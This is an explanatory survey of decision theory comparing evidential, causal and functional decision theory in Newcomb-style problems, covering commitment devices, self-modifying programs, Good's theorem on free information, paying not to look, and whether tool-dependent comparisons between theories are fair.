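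With an opaque box, a follower of EDT doesn't need a commitment device. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent who can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The fine is more than the extra $1,000 she would get from taking both, so anyone who signs will take one box. The predictor is 99% reliable, and certain to expect one-boxing from someone who has signed. A follower of EDT doesn't sign, because she expects $990,000 from one-boxing without the contract and only $700,000 with it. A follower of CDT signs if she can do so before the prediction, because she values signing at $700,000 and not signing at $501,000.

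The $501,000 comes from treating the box as equally likely to be full or empty if she doesn't sign. But a reflective follower of CDT knows that she will take both boxes without the contract, so she should expect about $11,000. She would pay at most $499,000 for the contract if she expected $501,000 without it, and at most $989,000 if she expected $11,000. She signs either way, but the $989,000 is a better measure of how badly she needs the device.

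A follower of CDT wants a commitment only if it can *cause* a better result, so the date of the prediction matters to her only because causes come before their effects. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion tends to cause both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and enjoyable. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat an argument from Yudkowsky's earlier work in which someone offers her the chance to commit to taking one box, before the predictor has made its forecast, and to commit to giving up smoking, before the cancer has spread. She accepts the first because it changes what the predictor will find when it examines her, but refuses the second because it would not affect the lesion and would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking.

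### Predictions before birth and knowledge from birth

Meacham supposes that the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born, so everything she does, including any act of binding, comes after it. A follower of CDT would then never commit to one-boxing, even if every possible commitment were available throughout her life. She takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. A follower of EDT takes one box if it is opaque, and commits to one-boxing before looking if it is transparent. With a 90% reliable predictor, the follower of CDT averages $101,000 and the follower of EDT averages $900,000. The wealth argument against CDT therefore still holds when binding is free.

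Such a forecast might rest on the agent's genes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the example of a predictor that examines her DNA at birth, and notes that CDT then recommends two-boxing from any standpoint after she is born. A parent who could choose the child's genes, however, might well choose those of a one-boxer.

CDT might favor taking one box if the predictor works by simulating the agent. If she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, her choice may be causing the forecast. She would also have to care about the real person's winnings even if she were the simulation. This argument doesn't obviously help when the predictor only reads DNA. The 2024 paper discusses the suggestion that the agent should identify with the prediction anyway, because it will match what she does, but that is a substantial addition to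 CDT.

Meacham's second limiting case is a problem for EDT. Suppose the agent's initial credences already make her certain of what is in the boxes. A follower of EDT normally binds herself before she learns the contents, but this agent has never been without that knowledge. She therefore never binds herself, and she usually ends up as poor as the follower of CDT.

Meacham denies that this is the same wealth argument aimed at EDT, though it looks like it. The argument has force against a theory when its ideal followers can expect beforehand to be richer if they choose one act, but then choose the other. In ordinary Transparent Newcomb, a follower of EDT is in this position before she looks. In the new case, someone born certain that the box is empty always expects one-boxers to get nothing and two-boxers to get $1,000, and she is right if her credences are accurate.

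A critic could try again with objective chances instead of the agent's own expectations. Suppose the predictor uses a chance process that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Going by the chances, a committed one-boxer does far better than a follower of EDT. Meacham's answer depends on whether the agent knows the chances. If she doesn't, the critic is only exploiting her ignorance. If she does, it is no surprise that she does badly, because her certainty about the box violates the Principal Principle, which requires people to match their credences to the chances they know.

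The first reply works only if Meacham counts expectations based on correlation as well as those based on causation. In the before-birth case, a follower of CDT thinks that people who take one box are usually richer, but she never thinks that taking one box would *cause* her to be richer. If only causal expectations count, the before-birth case is no more of a problem for CDT than the first-credence case is for EDT. A causal theorist who rejected the original wealth argument will reject the contrast between the two cases for the same reason.

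The answer about chances also has a gap. The Principal Principle, as usually stated, makes an exception for people with direct information about the outcome. Someone who has watched a coin land heads shouldn't still assign heads a 50% probability. Likewise, if the agent is born with reliable *knowledge* of what is in the box, she isn't mistaken to be certain. Yet with a 90% reliable predictor, a population of such agents who followed EDT would average $101,000, while a population who one-boxed regardless of what they knew would average $900,000.

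What remains of Meacham's defence is that no follower of EDT in this case ever has a reason, by her own lights, to want to be a one-boxer. That is enough to defend EDT here if a fair comparison has to group people by what they know, as Ahmed requires. But defenders of FDT group together everyone in the same general type of situation, so for them the case still counts against EDT.

### Rewriting the decision rule

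An agent might replace her decision rule instead of binding herself to particular acts. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a computer program that follows CDT and can edit its own code. They show that its edits would fix only part of what is wrong with CDT.

In their main example, the program will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The program can edit itself at time 1, and someone copies it at time 2. Both versions can edit themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4.

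At time 1, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself as a cooperator, because the copy will then be a cooperator too and the program will get 2 instead of 1. If the program misses this chance, then at time 3 the copy is separate and the program can't affect it. If p is the program's credence that the copy will cooperate, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so CDT now recommends staying a defector. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

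A follower of CDT who can rewrite her decision rule at time t will generally adopt one that always selects the act it would have been best to commit to at t, judged by what her acts at t could cause. Under the new rule, she takes one box if the predictor examines her after t. She takes both if the predictor examined her before t, even if it correctly foresaw the rewrite, because nothing she does at t can affect a prediction based on that earlier examination.

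Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this in a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy program's original code and a virus that would cost the researcher and the program $150 million each. The program can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The researcher will study the code and release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. Before the researcher decides, the program can edit itself so that it would never pay.

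If the program were the kind that would edit itself to refuse blackmail, the researcher would foresee the refusal and leave the program alone. But the researcher's forecast is based on the old code, which the program can no longer change. If p is the program's credence that the virus is coming, it expects to lose p × $150 million with the edit and p × $100 million without it, so CDT tells it not to make the edit. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if it were sure of the blackmail, it would even pay $49 million to avoid becoming a program that refuses. The researcher foresees that the program won't make the edit, and so releases the virus.

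According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to abandon CDT for future problems and keep it for those already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not call a theory rational if it advises its followers to replace it. But the advice is not contradictory, because the program has the same aims and uses the same formula at time 1 and time 3, and only its edit at time 1 would have altered the copy.

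Soares and Fallenstein add that EDT is unstable in a similar way, but the timing results suggest that it has a different deadline for changing the decision rule. A follower of EDT can have good reason to rewrite her rule even after the predictor has examined her, because the rewrite may be evidence of what it foresaw. Once she knows what the box contains, the rewrite is no longer evidence about the contents, so she has to make it before she looks.

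## Declining free information

A follower of EDT who wants the million in Transparent Newcomb has to make sure, before she sees what is in the boxes, that she will take only one. If nobody offers her a commitment device, she can shut her eyes. This is odd for a rational person, since free information seems worth having. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that getting free information before a choice never lowers expected utility. The proof doesn't work for EDT, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts against the theory.

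### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can either choose among several acts now or first learn the answer to some question and then choose among the same acts. According to Good's theorem, learning first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now, and a higher one if the answer might change her choice. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Brian Skyrms (1990) reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two unpublished pages in the 1920s.

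Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a $1 bet at even odds on a racehorse called Red Rum. Say the agent gives the horse a 50% chance, so that betting and not betting are both worth nothing to her. A tipster then offers her a free forecast. She thinks he is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. She would give the horse a 70% chance if he forecast a win and a 30% chance if he forecast a loss. If he forecasts a win, she will bet, and the bet will be worth $0.40 to her. If he forecasts a loss, she will keep her money. Listening to him is therefore worth:

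0.5 × $0.40 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.20

The tip may still mislead her on the day, but she can't expect to lose by listening, because she can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway.

The general proof has the same structure. Write E for a possible answer, and A, K and V for acts, circumstances and values, as in the CDT formula. The two plans are then worth:

Choose now: the highest, over all acts A, of Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

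Learn, then choose: Σ P(E) × (the highest, over all acts A, of Σ P(K | E) × V(A and K))

On the first plan, the agent picks one act and keeps it whatever the answer would have been. On the second, she picks the best act for each answer, and the average of these best results is at least as high as the best average she could get from a single act. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants the highest total income. Giving each American state the tax regime that suits it best will produce at least as much total income as imposing one regime on all fifty.

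### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms spells out several of Good's assumptions. One is that finding out changes nothing else that matters. Costello breaks this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Another is that the agent is certain that she will update her credences correctly and then choose the best act by her new credences. Someone who knows that she will always pick the worst act is better off not learning which one it is.

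Ahmed and Salow find two further assumptions that are easier to miss. The first is that the things the agent might learn do not overlap. They imagine a clock with no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells the agent only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she wrongly concludes that the hand is probably at an even number. When the hand is at an even number, she wrongly concludes that it is probably at an odd one. If she can pay 60 cents for a bet on either "odd" or "even" that returns $1 if it wins, she will buy the losing bet every time she glances at the clock.

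The second is that her preferences must satisfy the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if two gambles have the same payoff in some event, changing that shared payoff should not change how she ranks the gambles. Many people who dislike risk violate the axiom, and some decision theorists think they are entitled to.

EDT's trouble has a different cause. In both of Good's formulas, the probability of a circumstance is the same whichever act the agent is considering. CDT does the same, but EDT uses P(K | A), which can differ from act to act. Skyrms uses a Newcomb problem to show that the theorem then fails. The experimenter offers a free peek at the opaque box, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who get the offer. A follower of EDT refuses because she knows that she would take both boxes after peeking, which would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

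In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz identifies a condition that Good's proof requires and EDT violates. Each possible observation must be as likely if the agent looks as it would be if she chose any of the acts without looking. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor, the opaque box is empty with probability 0.1 if she takes it alone without looking. If she looks, she will take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty with probability 0.9.

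Schwarz also shows what happens if one applies Good's formula to EDT regardless. Suppose the agent expects to refuse the peek and take one box, so that her credence that the box is full is 0.9. She knows that after looking she would take both boxes. The formula then gives looking a value of:

0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000

That would make looking $1,000 better than taking one box unseen. But the 0.9 assumes that she expects not to look. Conditional on looking, her credence that the box is full is only 0.1, so looking is worth only $101,000.

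Skyrms argues that the theorem holds for CDT as long as the information is really free and only tells the agent which circumstance she is in. Schwarz is less sure, and offers two cases in which a follower of CDT would also refuse to learn something. In one, a psychologist works out which of two boxes the agent would take without a hint, and puts $1 in it. Someone else then offers her a note naming the box with the dollar, which she thinks is 90% likely to be right. She can expect the full dollar if she doesn't read the note, but only 90 cents if she does, because she will then take the box it names.

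In the other case, she can look out of the window to check for rain before choosing a box. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it expected her to look, and $2 in the white box if it didn't. She thinks the two forecasts equally likely. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which is worth $1 to her. If she does look, looking convinces her that the money is in the black box, so she takes that one, though by her credences before looking it is worth only 50 cents. She is harmed by learning that she looked, whatever the weather turns out to be.

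### Paying not to look

Wells describes a case he calls Viewcomb, which has the same boxes and prizes as Newcomb's problem. The agent may look inside the opaque box for free before she chooses, but she must pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor forecast only whether she would take one box or both.

A reflective follower of EDT knows that she will take both boxes if she looks, whatever she sees, and one box if she pays not to look. With a 90% reliable predictor, looking and then taking both is worth $101,000 to her, and taking one box unseen is worth $900,000 before the fee. She therefore pays any fee below the difference, $799,000. In general, if the predictor is right with probability r, she will pay any fee below (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. This limit is $979,000 for a 99% reliable predictor and falls to zero at 50.05%, where EDT stops favouring one box.

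A follower of CDT takes both boxes whether or not she has looked, so paying would only lose her the fee, and she won't pay anything. She has no practical reason to look either, since nothing she could see would change her choice.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a similar case, Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the box unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor is also good at telling whether she will pay, but an agent who follows EDT still pays.

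If the fee is $1, followers of EDT average $899,999 and followers of CDT average $101,000. Even at a fee of $700,000, followers of EDT average almost twice as much. Wells, a critic of EDT, accepts that causal theorists can't use Viewcomb for a wealth argument of their own. Someone who looks for free and takes one box anyway does best, averaging $900,000. Wells calls this behaviour insane and attributes its success to golden opportunities. Defenders of FDT would disagree, at least about someone who sees the million.

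### Ignorance in place of a commitment

Before she looks, a follower of EDT would be just as happy to look and then take one box, which she also values at $900,000. She declines the information only because she would take both boxes after seeing it. A device that committed her to one box would solve this, and she would pay up to $799,000 for that too if someone offered it after the prediction but before she looked. The device would remove the option of taking both boxes, whereas ignorance leaves that option open but removes her reason for taking it.

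Ignorance is less flexible than commitment, however. It helps only if, without the information, she would make the choice she would have committed herself to. It can't lead her to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, as a partial commitment could. It is also sometimes impractical. Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, would have to decide whether to pay the driver without noticing that she had reached the city.

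For a follower of CDT, ignorance is no substitute for commitment. It can only change her credence that the box is full, and at every credence two-boxing is worth $1,000 more to her than one-boxing. Even a blindfolded hitchhiker who followed CDT would refuse to pay, since paying can't cause a rescue that either has or hasn't already happened. To do better, she needs something that will change her later act, and it must be in place early enough to affect the forecast.

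Everitt and colleagues get a matching result for agents who plan several steps ahead. They find two ways of extending EDT to such agents. An action-evidential agent treats only her next act as evidence about the world, while a policy-evidential agent treats everything she plans to do as evidence. The predictor in the paper is wrong 1% of the time.

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Sequential CDT |
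|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Both evidential agents avoid looking, and the follower of CDT is indifferent. The action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking. The policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000, the same as Wells's reflective agent with this predictor, because both take into account that looking will lead to two-boxing. The action-evidential agent would pay less because in this model the act of looking is no evidence about the box, and she begins by thinking it equally likely to be full or empty. The policy-evidential agent also values looking and then taking one box at $990,000, but she can't carry out that plan because she would prefer to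 take both boxes once she had looked.

An agent may even have reason to avoid learning about her own mind. Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who notices what she is about to do will take both boxes. Skyrms doubts that noticing would have this effect, but he grants it for the sake of argument and asks whether a follower of EDT should take notice. If noticing would lead her to take both boxes, EDT may recommend against it, just as it recommends against looking in the box. So this defence of EDT depends on the agent using information that EDT may recommend ignoring.

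### The Yankees and the Red Sox

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) borrows from the singer Edith Piaf the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He argues that EDT, unlike CDT, violates this principle. His example of the two baseball teams is another case in which a follower of EDT would rather not receive a piece of information.

As before, the Yankees win 90% of the games, and a perfect predictor tells the agent whether her bet will win before she places it. Under EDT, the bets are worth the following amounts before and after she hears from the predictor:

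| What the agent has heard | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | gain of $0.70 | loss of $0.70 |
| "Your bet will win" | gain of $1 | gain of $2 |
| "Your bet will lose" | loss of $2 | loss of $1 |

So followers of EDT lose 70 cents a game on average, while followers of CDT gain 70 cents if they ignore the messages and back the Yankees. Over the series of ten games that Meacham describes, that is a loss of $7 against a gain of $7. (Meacham also has to exclude anyone who would back the Red Sox on hearing that she will win and the Yankees on hearing that she will lose. No message to her could be true if the Yankees were going to win.)

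According to Wells, Ahmed and Price reply that the argument combines the agent's expectation before the predictor speaks with EDT's advice afterwards. Before the predictor speaks, she expects to do worse by backing the Red Sox, and EDT recommends the Yankees. Afterwards, she expects to do better by backing the Red Sox, and EDT recommends them. EDT therefore never recommends a bet that she expects, at that time, to be worse.

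This is a good answer to the charge that EDT recommends a foreseeably worse bet, but it doesn't change how much money people have. Someone who hears the predictor before every game and then follows EDT will lose 70 cents a game on average, and she can work this out before the season begins. Whether her losses count against EDT depends on whether we should compare people by the information they had when they chose, which was disputed earlier. Isaacs and Levinstein have a different reservation. They find it odd to have predictions about whether bets will win, and odd that the argument applies only to the long run.

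### Silencing the predictor

Wells tries to repair the argument by letting the agent pay a small fee, before the series begins, to silence the predictor for all the games. This puts the comparison at a single time, before anyone has heard anything.

A reflective follower of EDT pays for the silence, because she expects to back the Red Sox and lose 70 cents a game without it, and to back the Yankees and gain 70 cents a game with it. The silence is therefore worth up to $1.40 a game to her, or $14 over ten games. Meacham points out that she would do just as well by committing herself to the Yankees in advance, if she could.

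It looks as though a follower of CDT should keep her money, back the Yankees whatever she hears, and end up richer by the amount of the fee. Wells proves that she can't expect to do this if she is reflective. Suppose that she hasn't paid and the predictor tells her that she will lose. Let q be her credence that the Yankees will win. Under CDT, the bets are worth:

Yankees: q × $1 − (1 − q) × $2 = $3q − $2

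Red Sox: (1 − q) × $2 − q × $1 = $2 − $3q

The Yankees are the better bet only if q, her credence that they will win, is above two-thirds. But she knows that she will lose, so the Yankees will win if and only if she bets on the Red Sox. Her credence that she will bet on the Red Sox must therefore also be q. Now suppose that CDT recommends the Yankees. Since she expects to follow CDT, she is confident that she will bet on them, which makes q low. But then the Yankees are the worse bet, which contradicts the supposition.

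She can't settle on the Red Sox either. If she expects to back them, she must think the Yankees will win, so CDT recommends betting on the Yankees. The two bets look equally good to her only if she is exactly one-third confident that she will back the Yankees. Wells suggests she might go back and forth forever. So she too pays the fee to make sure she always backs the Yankees, and she ends up no richer than the follower of EDT.

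The usual figure of a 70-cent gain for CDT is right only if she starts without any beliefs about how she is going to bet. According to Wells, Arntzenius acknowledges this assumption in a footnote. An agent without such beliefs learns nothing about the game from the message, so q stays at 0.9. The assumption is strange for someone who knows which theory she follows.

Wells's proof rules out the one expectation that would make the fee pointless, but it doesn't fix a maximum price for CDT. How much silence is worth depends on what the agent would do without it, and CDT gives no stable answer. In a similar case from Skyrms, a demon has put money in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to choose. Skyrms doesn't blame CDT for her indecision. Deliberation that might never end isn't free, so Good's theorem doesn't apply to it, and she may do better to decide at once.

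The result makes the case a weak argument for causal theorists to use against EDT. It is also in tension with the claim that only EDT breaks Piaf's rule, because a reflective follower of CDT can see in advance that she won't reliably make the bets she now wants to make.

### Defect or protection?

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's reply that in some senses of the charge every standard theory is ostrich-like, and in others not even EDT is. Ahmed himself calls a theory ostrich-like if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance with a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking a pill that made an agent certain of a million would be no evidence that the million was there. Paying the fee in Viewcomb is evidence of the million, because it leads to one-boxing.

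Ulysses has good reason not to hear the sirens, because he expects them to convince him that the rocks are safe, and he knows now that this belief would be false. The EDT agent in Viewcomb does not have this excuse, since she pays to avoid information that she knows to be accurate. On Skyrms's test, an agent trusts a future change of mind if, supposing that she will end up with a certain credence, she would adopt that credence now. Ulysses fails this test, but the agent in Viewcomb passes it because she fully accepts that if she looks and becomes certain that the box is empty, it will be empty.

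People can have other good reasons to restrict their own later choices. Meacham mentions people who expect to forget something, people who expect their values to change, and an alcoholic who stays away from a bar because she would give in and drink. None of these reasons applies in Viewcomb, where the agent will remember everything, want the same things and follow the same theory. She is guarding against a later choice that EDT itself will recommend.

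This does look like a fault in EDT, but CDT has a similar one. Before the prediction, a follower of CDT would pay a lot to stop herself from taking both boxes later, even though CDT will then recommend taking both. A causal theorist can explain that she has lost her influence over the prediction by then, just as an evidential theorist can explain that a follower of EDT has learned what was in the box. A critic who finds only the second explanation embarrassing needs some reason to think that learning something should never put an agent at odds with her earlier plans.

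Good's theorem can't supply that reason, because its proof relies on the probabilities that CDT uses and EDT rejects. Ahmed and Salow make a similar point about people who dislike risk. They deny that the appeal of free evidence is a neutral premise for arguing against them, since whether the evidence is worth having depends on the theory in dispute.

Their substitute for Good's theorem is also more favourable to EDT. They argue that a rational agent should always welcome a free chance to make her *act* depend on the answer to a question in any way she likes, including doing the same thing whatever the answer is. Looking first is worthwhile only when it gives her that chance. Ahmed and Salow don't discuss Newcomb's problem, but their principle fits Viewcomb well. A follower of EDT would gladly choose now from a list of plans that included "take one box, whatever is inside". Looking gives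 her only one plan, to take both boxes whatever is inside, and she already knows that she doesn't want it.

Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT is mistaken, but even they don't regard the fee in Optional Newcomb as its worst result. The agent pays to prevent a later choice she now thinks is bad, and she would keep her dollar if she could commit herself instead. They are more critical of EDT's recommendation in their own Torture case, which is to pay even though no later choice depends on it.

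A follower of EDT is therefore sensible to pay, given what she expects to do after looking. A critic would do better to attack her preference for one box before she looks, which CDT rejects, or her preference for both boxes afterwards, which FDT rejects. The fee is also worth paying in Viewcomb because the predictor usually gives a million dollars to people who will pay it and take one box. In Wells's later case, Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines what is in the box, so paying no longer brings that reward, but a follower of EDT still pays $2,000 to avoid looking at a light.

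## How unequal tools change which theory does better

In Transparent Newcomb, a blindfold makes a follower of EDT rich but doesn't help a follower of CDT, who needs a commitment device before the prediction is made. Comparing the two theories by their winnings therefore requires first deciding which tools the agents get. The table gives the average winnings with a 90% reliable predictor and free tools. The figures were calculated for this report from the EDT and CDT formulas.

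| Free tool on offer | Follower of EDT | Follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| None | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Blindfold | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Commitment to one box, after the prediction but before looking | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Commitment to one box, before the prediction | $900,000 | $900,000 |

Both agents are reflective, and the predictor foresees each agent's final choice, including any use of a tool. If it predicted only what each agent would do without a tool, no tool would help, and every figure in the table would be $101,000.

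The table also assumes that the device commits the agent to always taking one box. An agent who can see whether the million is there has four policies, as *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. She can always take one box, always take both, take one box only if the million is there, or take one box only if it is missing. With MacDermott and colleagues' predictor, committing to take one box only if the million is there would do slightly better than committing to always take one. At 90% reliability, making this commitment before the prediction would be worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100 under either theory.

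### Choosing the winner

Within each row, followers of EDT either tie with followers of CDT or beat them by $799,000. The picture changes if the two contestants come from different rows:

- EDT with a blindfold beats CDT with nothing, by $799,000.
- CDT with an early commitment beats EDT with nothing, also by $799,000.
- EDT with a blindfold ties with CDT with an early commitment.

An organiser who controls the tools can therefore get any ranking she likes without changing the boxes, the prizes or the predictor. She can also set the margin by charging fees. Suppose she charges the follower of EDT $500,000 for the blindfold, which is well below the most that agent would pay, and gives the follower of CDT an early commitment for free. CDT then wins by $500,000. If she swaps the two prices, EDT wins by the same amount.

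Counting wins across all the combinations of tools is a poor way to compare the theories, because the count depends on how many rows someone happened to put in the table. There are sixteen ways to give each contestant one of the four sets of tools. EDT wins nine of them, CDT wins one, and six are ties. Adding a second style of blindfold would give EDT sixteen wins out of twenty-five.

Weatherson claims more broadly that for almost any two theories, there are cases where the first does better on average and cases where the second does. Here, a single case can produce both results if the tools vary.

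Even when both agents earn the same amount, the tie doesn't compare the two theories' advice about which boxes to take. A follower of CDT who earns $900,000 by binding herself has profited from CDT's advice about commitment devices. As Schwarz puts it, she no longer decides anything when she reaches the boxes and blindly carries out the plan. CDT still advises taking both boxes, but she no longer has that choice to make. The follower of EDT in the blindfold still has both options and takes one box because EDT recommends it, so only her result tests her theory's advice about the boxes.

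### Four kinds of equality

An organiser who wanted a fair comparison could try to equalise which tools the agents can have, when they can have them, what they pay for them, and how useful the tools are to each agent.

The requirement that both agents have the same options is hard to object to. Gallow's one-boxer, Erica, says that nobody should count as more rational "just because you're able to do something I can't". The case for equal prices is just as clear, since otherwise a difference in winnings may come entirely from a difference in fees.

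Giving both followers the device at the same time can produce very unequal winnings, as the third row of the table shows. But they tie if the follower of EDT gets it late and the follower of CDT gets it early.

The reason is that only the follower of EDT has any use for the late device or the blindfold. The first three equalities still hold for the late device, because both agents can have it at the same moment and for free.

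The mismatch can also be reversed, as in the original Newcomb's problem, where only a follower of CDT has any use for an early commitment device. If the device cost $300,000 for either agent, the CDT agent would buy it and end up with $600,000, while the EDT agent would end up with $900,000. The CDT agent would still be far richer than if she had never been offered the device.

A causal theorist has a decent case that it is fair to demand that a tool be equally useful to both theories. If an archery club lends both finalists the same left-handed bow, the left-hander's win is poor evidence of greater skill. The first three equalities do not prevent this sort of rigging, because an organiser who knows both theories can pick a tool that suits only one of them and offer it to everybody on identical terms.

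The analogy is flawed because a decision theory is meant to guide the choice of which options to use, whereas being left-handed is no part of being good at archery. The late device makes anyone who uses it take one box, and its users average $900,000. A follower of CDT turns it down because that is the right choice under CDT.

The fourth demand also excludes too much. Taken strictly, it disqualifies every problem in which the two theories disagree, because they can give different advice only where they value some option differently. The late offer, for example, is a version of Newcomb's problem. If it is unfair because only a follower of EDT has any use for the device, then Newcomb's problem is unfair because only a follower of EDT has any use for the option of taking one box. A causal theorist may be happy to see Newcomb's problem disqualified, but her usual objection is that the two groups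 face boxes with different contents, and that objection doesn't depend on how useful anyone finds the options.

Wells makes a related point about tools that nobody has. He says that a lack both groups share can't explain why one does worse than the other. One could extend this to tools that everybody has, and argue that if both agents are free to use the late device, it can't be what makes one of them richer. But I think something both sides share can still be part of the explanation. Suppose that two neighbouring farms have no irrigation, and that in a dry year the one growing rice fails while the one growing millet survives. The lack of irrigation and the choice of crop both help explain the difference, so the rice farmer can't blame the lack of irrigation alone. Likewise, the explanation of the $799,000 gap has to mention both the device and the theory whose followers refuse it.

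The blindfold is a more doubtful case than the late device because its result depends on who wears it. A follower of EDT will take one box while wearing it and a follower of CDT will take two, and each knows this about herself. Erica's standard for facing the same choice includes assigning the same probabilities to one's own options, so two reflective agents with different theories fail it even before either picks up the blindfold.

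With the late device, accepting leads to taking one box and refusing leads to taking both, whichever theory the agent follows. A milder version of the fourth demand would require only that a tool lead to the same later acts whoever uses it. That seems reasonable to me, and it counts against the blindfold row but not against the late device. It doesn't help the evidential theorist much, though, because the causal theorist will answer the late offer exactly as she answers Newcomb's problem.

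### A game with four boxes

*Two New Newcomb Variants*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer whom a commenter calls Eva, includes a game in which followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all finish with different amounts. Four transparent boxes contain $1 each. Each box belongs to a different superintelligent host, who wins if the player takes it. Before the player comes in, each host may put $100 into any or all of the other three boxes, but he can't change his own. The hosts can predict how the player will choose.

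The CDT follower looks at the boxes and takes the one with the most money. Adding money to a rival's box would help the rival, so no host adds any, and the CDT follower leaves with $1.

The EDT follower would also get $1 if she looked, so she puts on a blindfold before going on stage. She then weighs the two boxes on the left together and the two on the right together, and picks at random from the heavier pair, or from all four if the pairs weigh the same. Now each host wants his pair to be heavy. He can't add to his own box, so he puts $100 in his partner's. A host who held back would leave his pair $100 lighter than the other and lose any chance of winning. Every box ends up with $101, so the pairs weigh the same and she leaves with $101.

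The follower of FDT decides to take a box with the least money. Each host therefore wants the other three boxes to be fuller than his own and puts $100 in each of them. Each box receives $300 on top of its original dollar, so she leaves with $301.

In the comments, a reader objects that EDT had a blindfold while CDT had nothing comparable, and Eva agrees that the complaint is valid. If the follower of CDT had learned the rules before the hosts made their predictions, he could have locked himself into an explosive collar that would kill him unless he took the box with the least money. He would then have left with $301, and a follower of EDT would have done the same. Eva chose the blindfold partly because it seemed a more interesting trick. It is also easier to make, and the player can learn the rules after the hosts act, as long as she has not yet seen the boxes.

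The reader first described EDT's plan as a commitment too, but later withdrew that. The agent never has to bind herself, because EDT recommends each step of the plan when she reaches it. Once she knows which pair is heavier, a random box from that pair contains more money on average than a random box from the other pair, so she wants to follow through.

A follower of CDT would also follow through at that point. The contents are fixed and he has only the two weights to go on, so he too should pick from the heavier pair. A blindfold could therefore help him here, although it never does in Transparent Newcomb. He would have to put it on before the hosts made their predictions, and he would need a blindfold he couldn't remove and a scale that could weigh boxes only in pairs. Otherwise he would peek or weigh the boxes singly as soon as the hosts had finished, since he could no longer influence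 them, and they would have foreseen this. With that equipment he would leave with $101, like the follower of EDT. She can use an ordinary blindfold, because for her, peeking would be evidence that the boxes hold only $1 each.

Another commenter found a better scheme for EDT. The agent sorts the boxes into pairs at random, compares the pairs, and takes a box from the lighter one. A host doesn't know which box will be paired with his, but if he puts $100 in each of the other three, he adds $200 to the opposing pair and only $100 to his own. So all the hosts do this, and the agent gets $301.

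Eva at first doubted that a follower of EDT would stick to this plan, since the heavier pair has more money in it, but then worked out what an imbalance would mean. If the player is someone who takes from the lighter pair, a host must have wrongly held back $100. The boxes then hold $301, $301, $301 and $201, and a box from the lighter pair is worth $251 on average. If she is someone who takes from the heavier pair, the hosts will have prepared for that, and she will get $101. Eva accepted the scheme on condition that the player learns only which pair is heavier, not what either pair weighs. If she knew the exact weights, she would know how much money there was, and her choice would no longer be evidence about it.

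So a blindfolded follower of EDT gets $101 if she has a scale that gives exact weights and $301 if she has a simple balance. The $301 equals what the follower of FDT gets without any equipment.

One commenter doubts that the hosts would behave as the post describes. If they are identical and know it, each can work out that none of them will gain an advantage. If they also slightly prefer to save their money, they will leave every box at $1 whatever the player does. All the tools would then be worthless, and all three theories would tie. The objection is reasonable, because the post's payoffs depend on the hosts competing rather naively.

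The post's second game has five boxes, and each host also has a grenade to put in one of them. Eva could not find a blindfold scheme that helped EDT in this game. By the post's estimates, which one commenter questions, followers of CDT and EDT expect about $152 and followers of FDT about $275. Eva jokingly suggests one last tool for EDT, which is to walk on stage blindfolded, ask a follower of FDT in the audience which box to pick, and take that one without looking.

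### Must the options be identical?

One could avoid these disputes by comparing people only when their situations and options are exactly the same. A commenter on LessWrong argued for this rule after the pseudonymous user "the gears to ascension" (2023) shared Topper's paper on FDT there.

The argument was about a transparent box holding either $1 or $100, which the agent can take or leave. A perfect predictor has filled it. If it foresaw that she would take $1 on seeing it, it put in $1 with 99% probability and $100 otherwise. If it foresaw that she would leave the $1, it put in $100 with 99% probability and $1 otherwise. A follower of EDT takes whatever she sees. A follower of FDT takes $100 but leaves $1. Their average winnings are:

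EDT: 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99

FDT: 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $0 = $99

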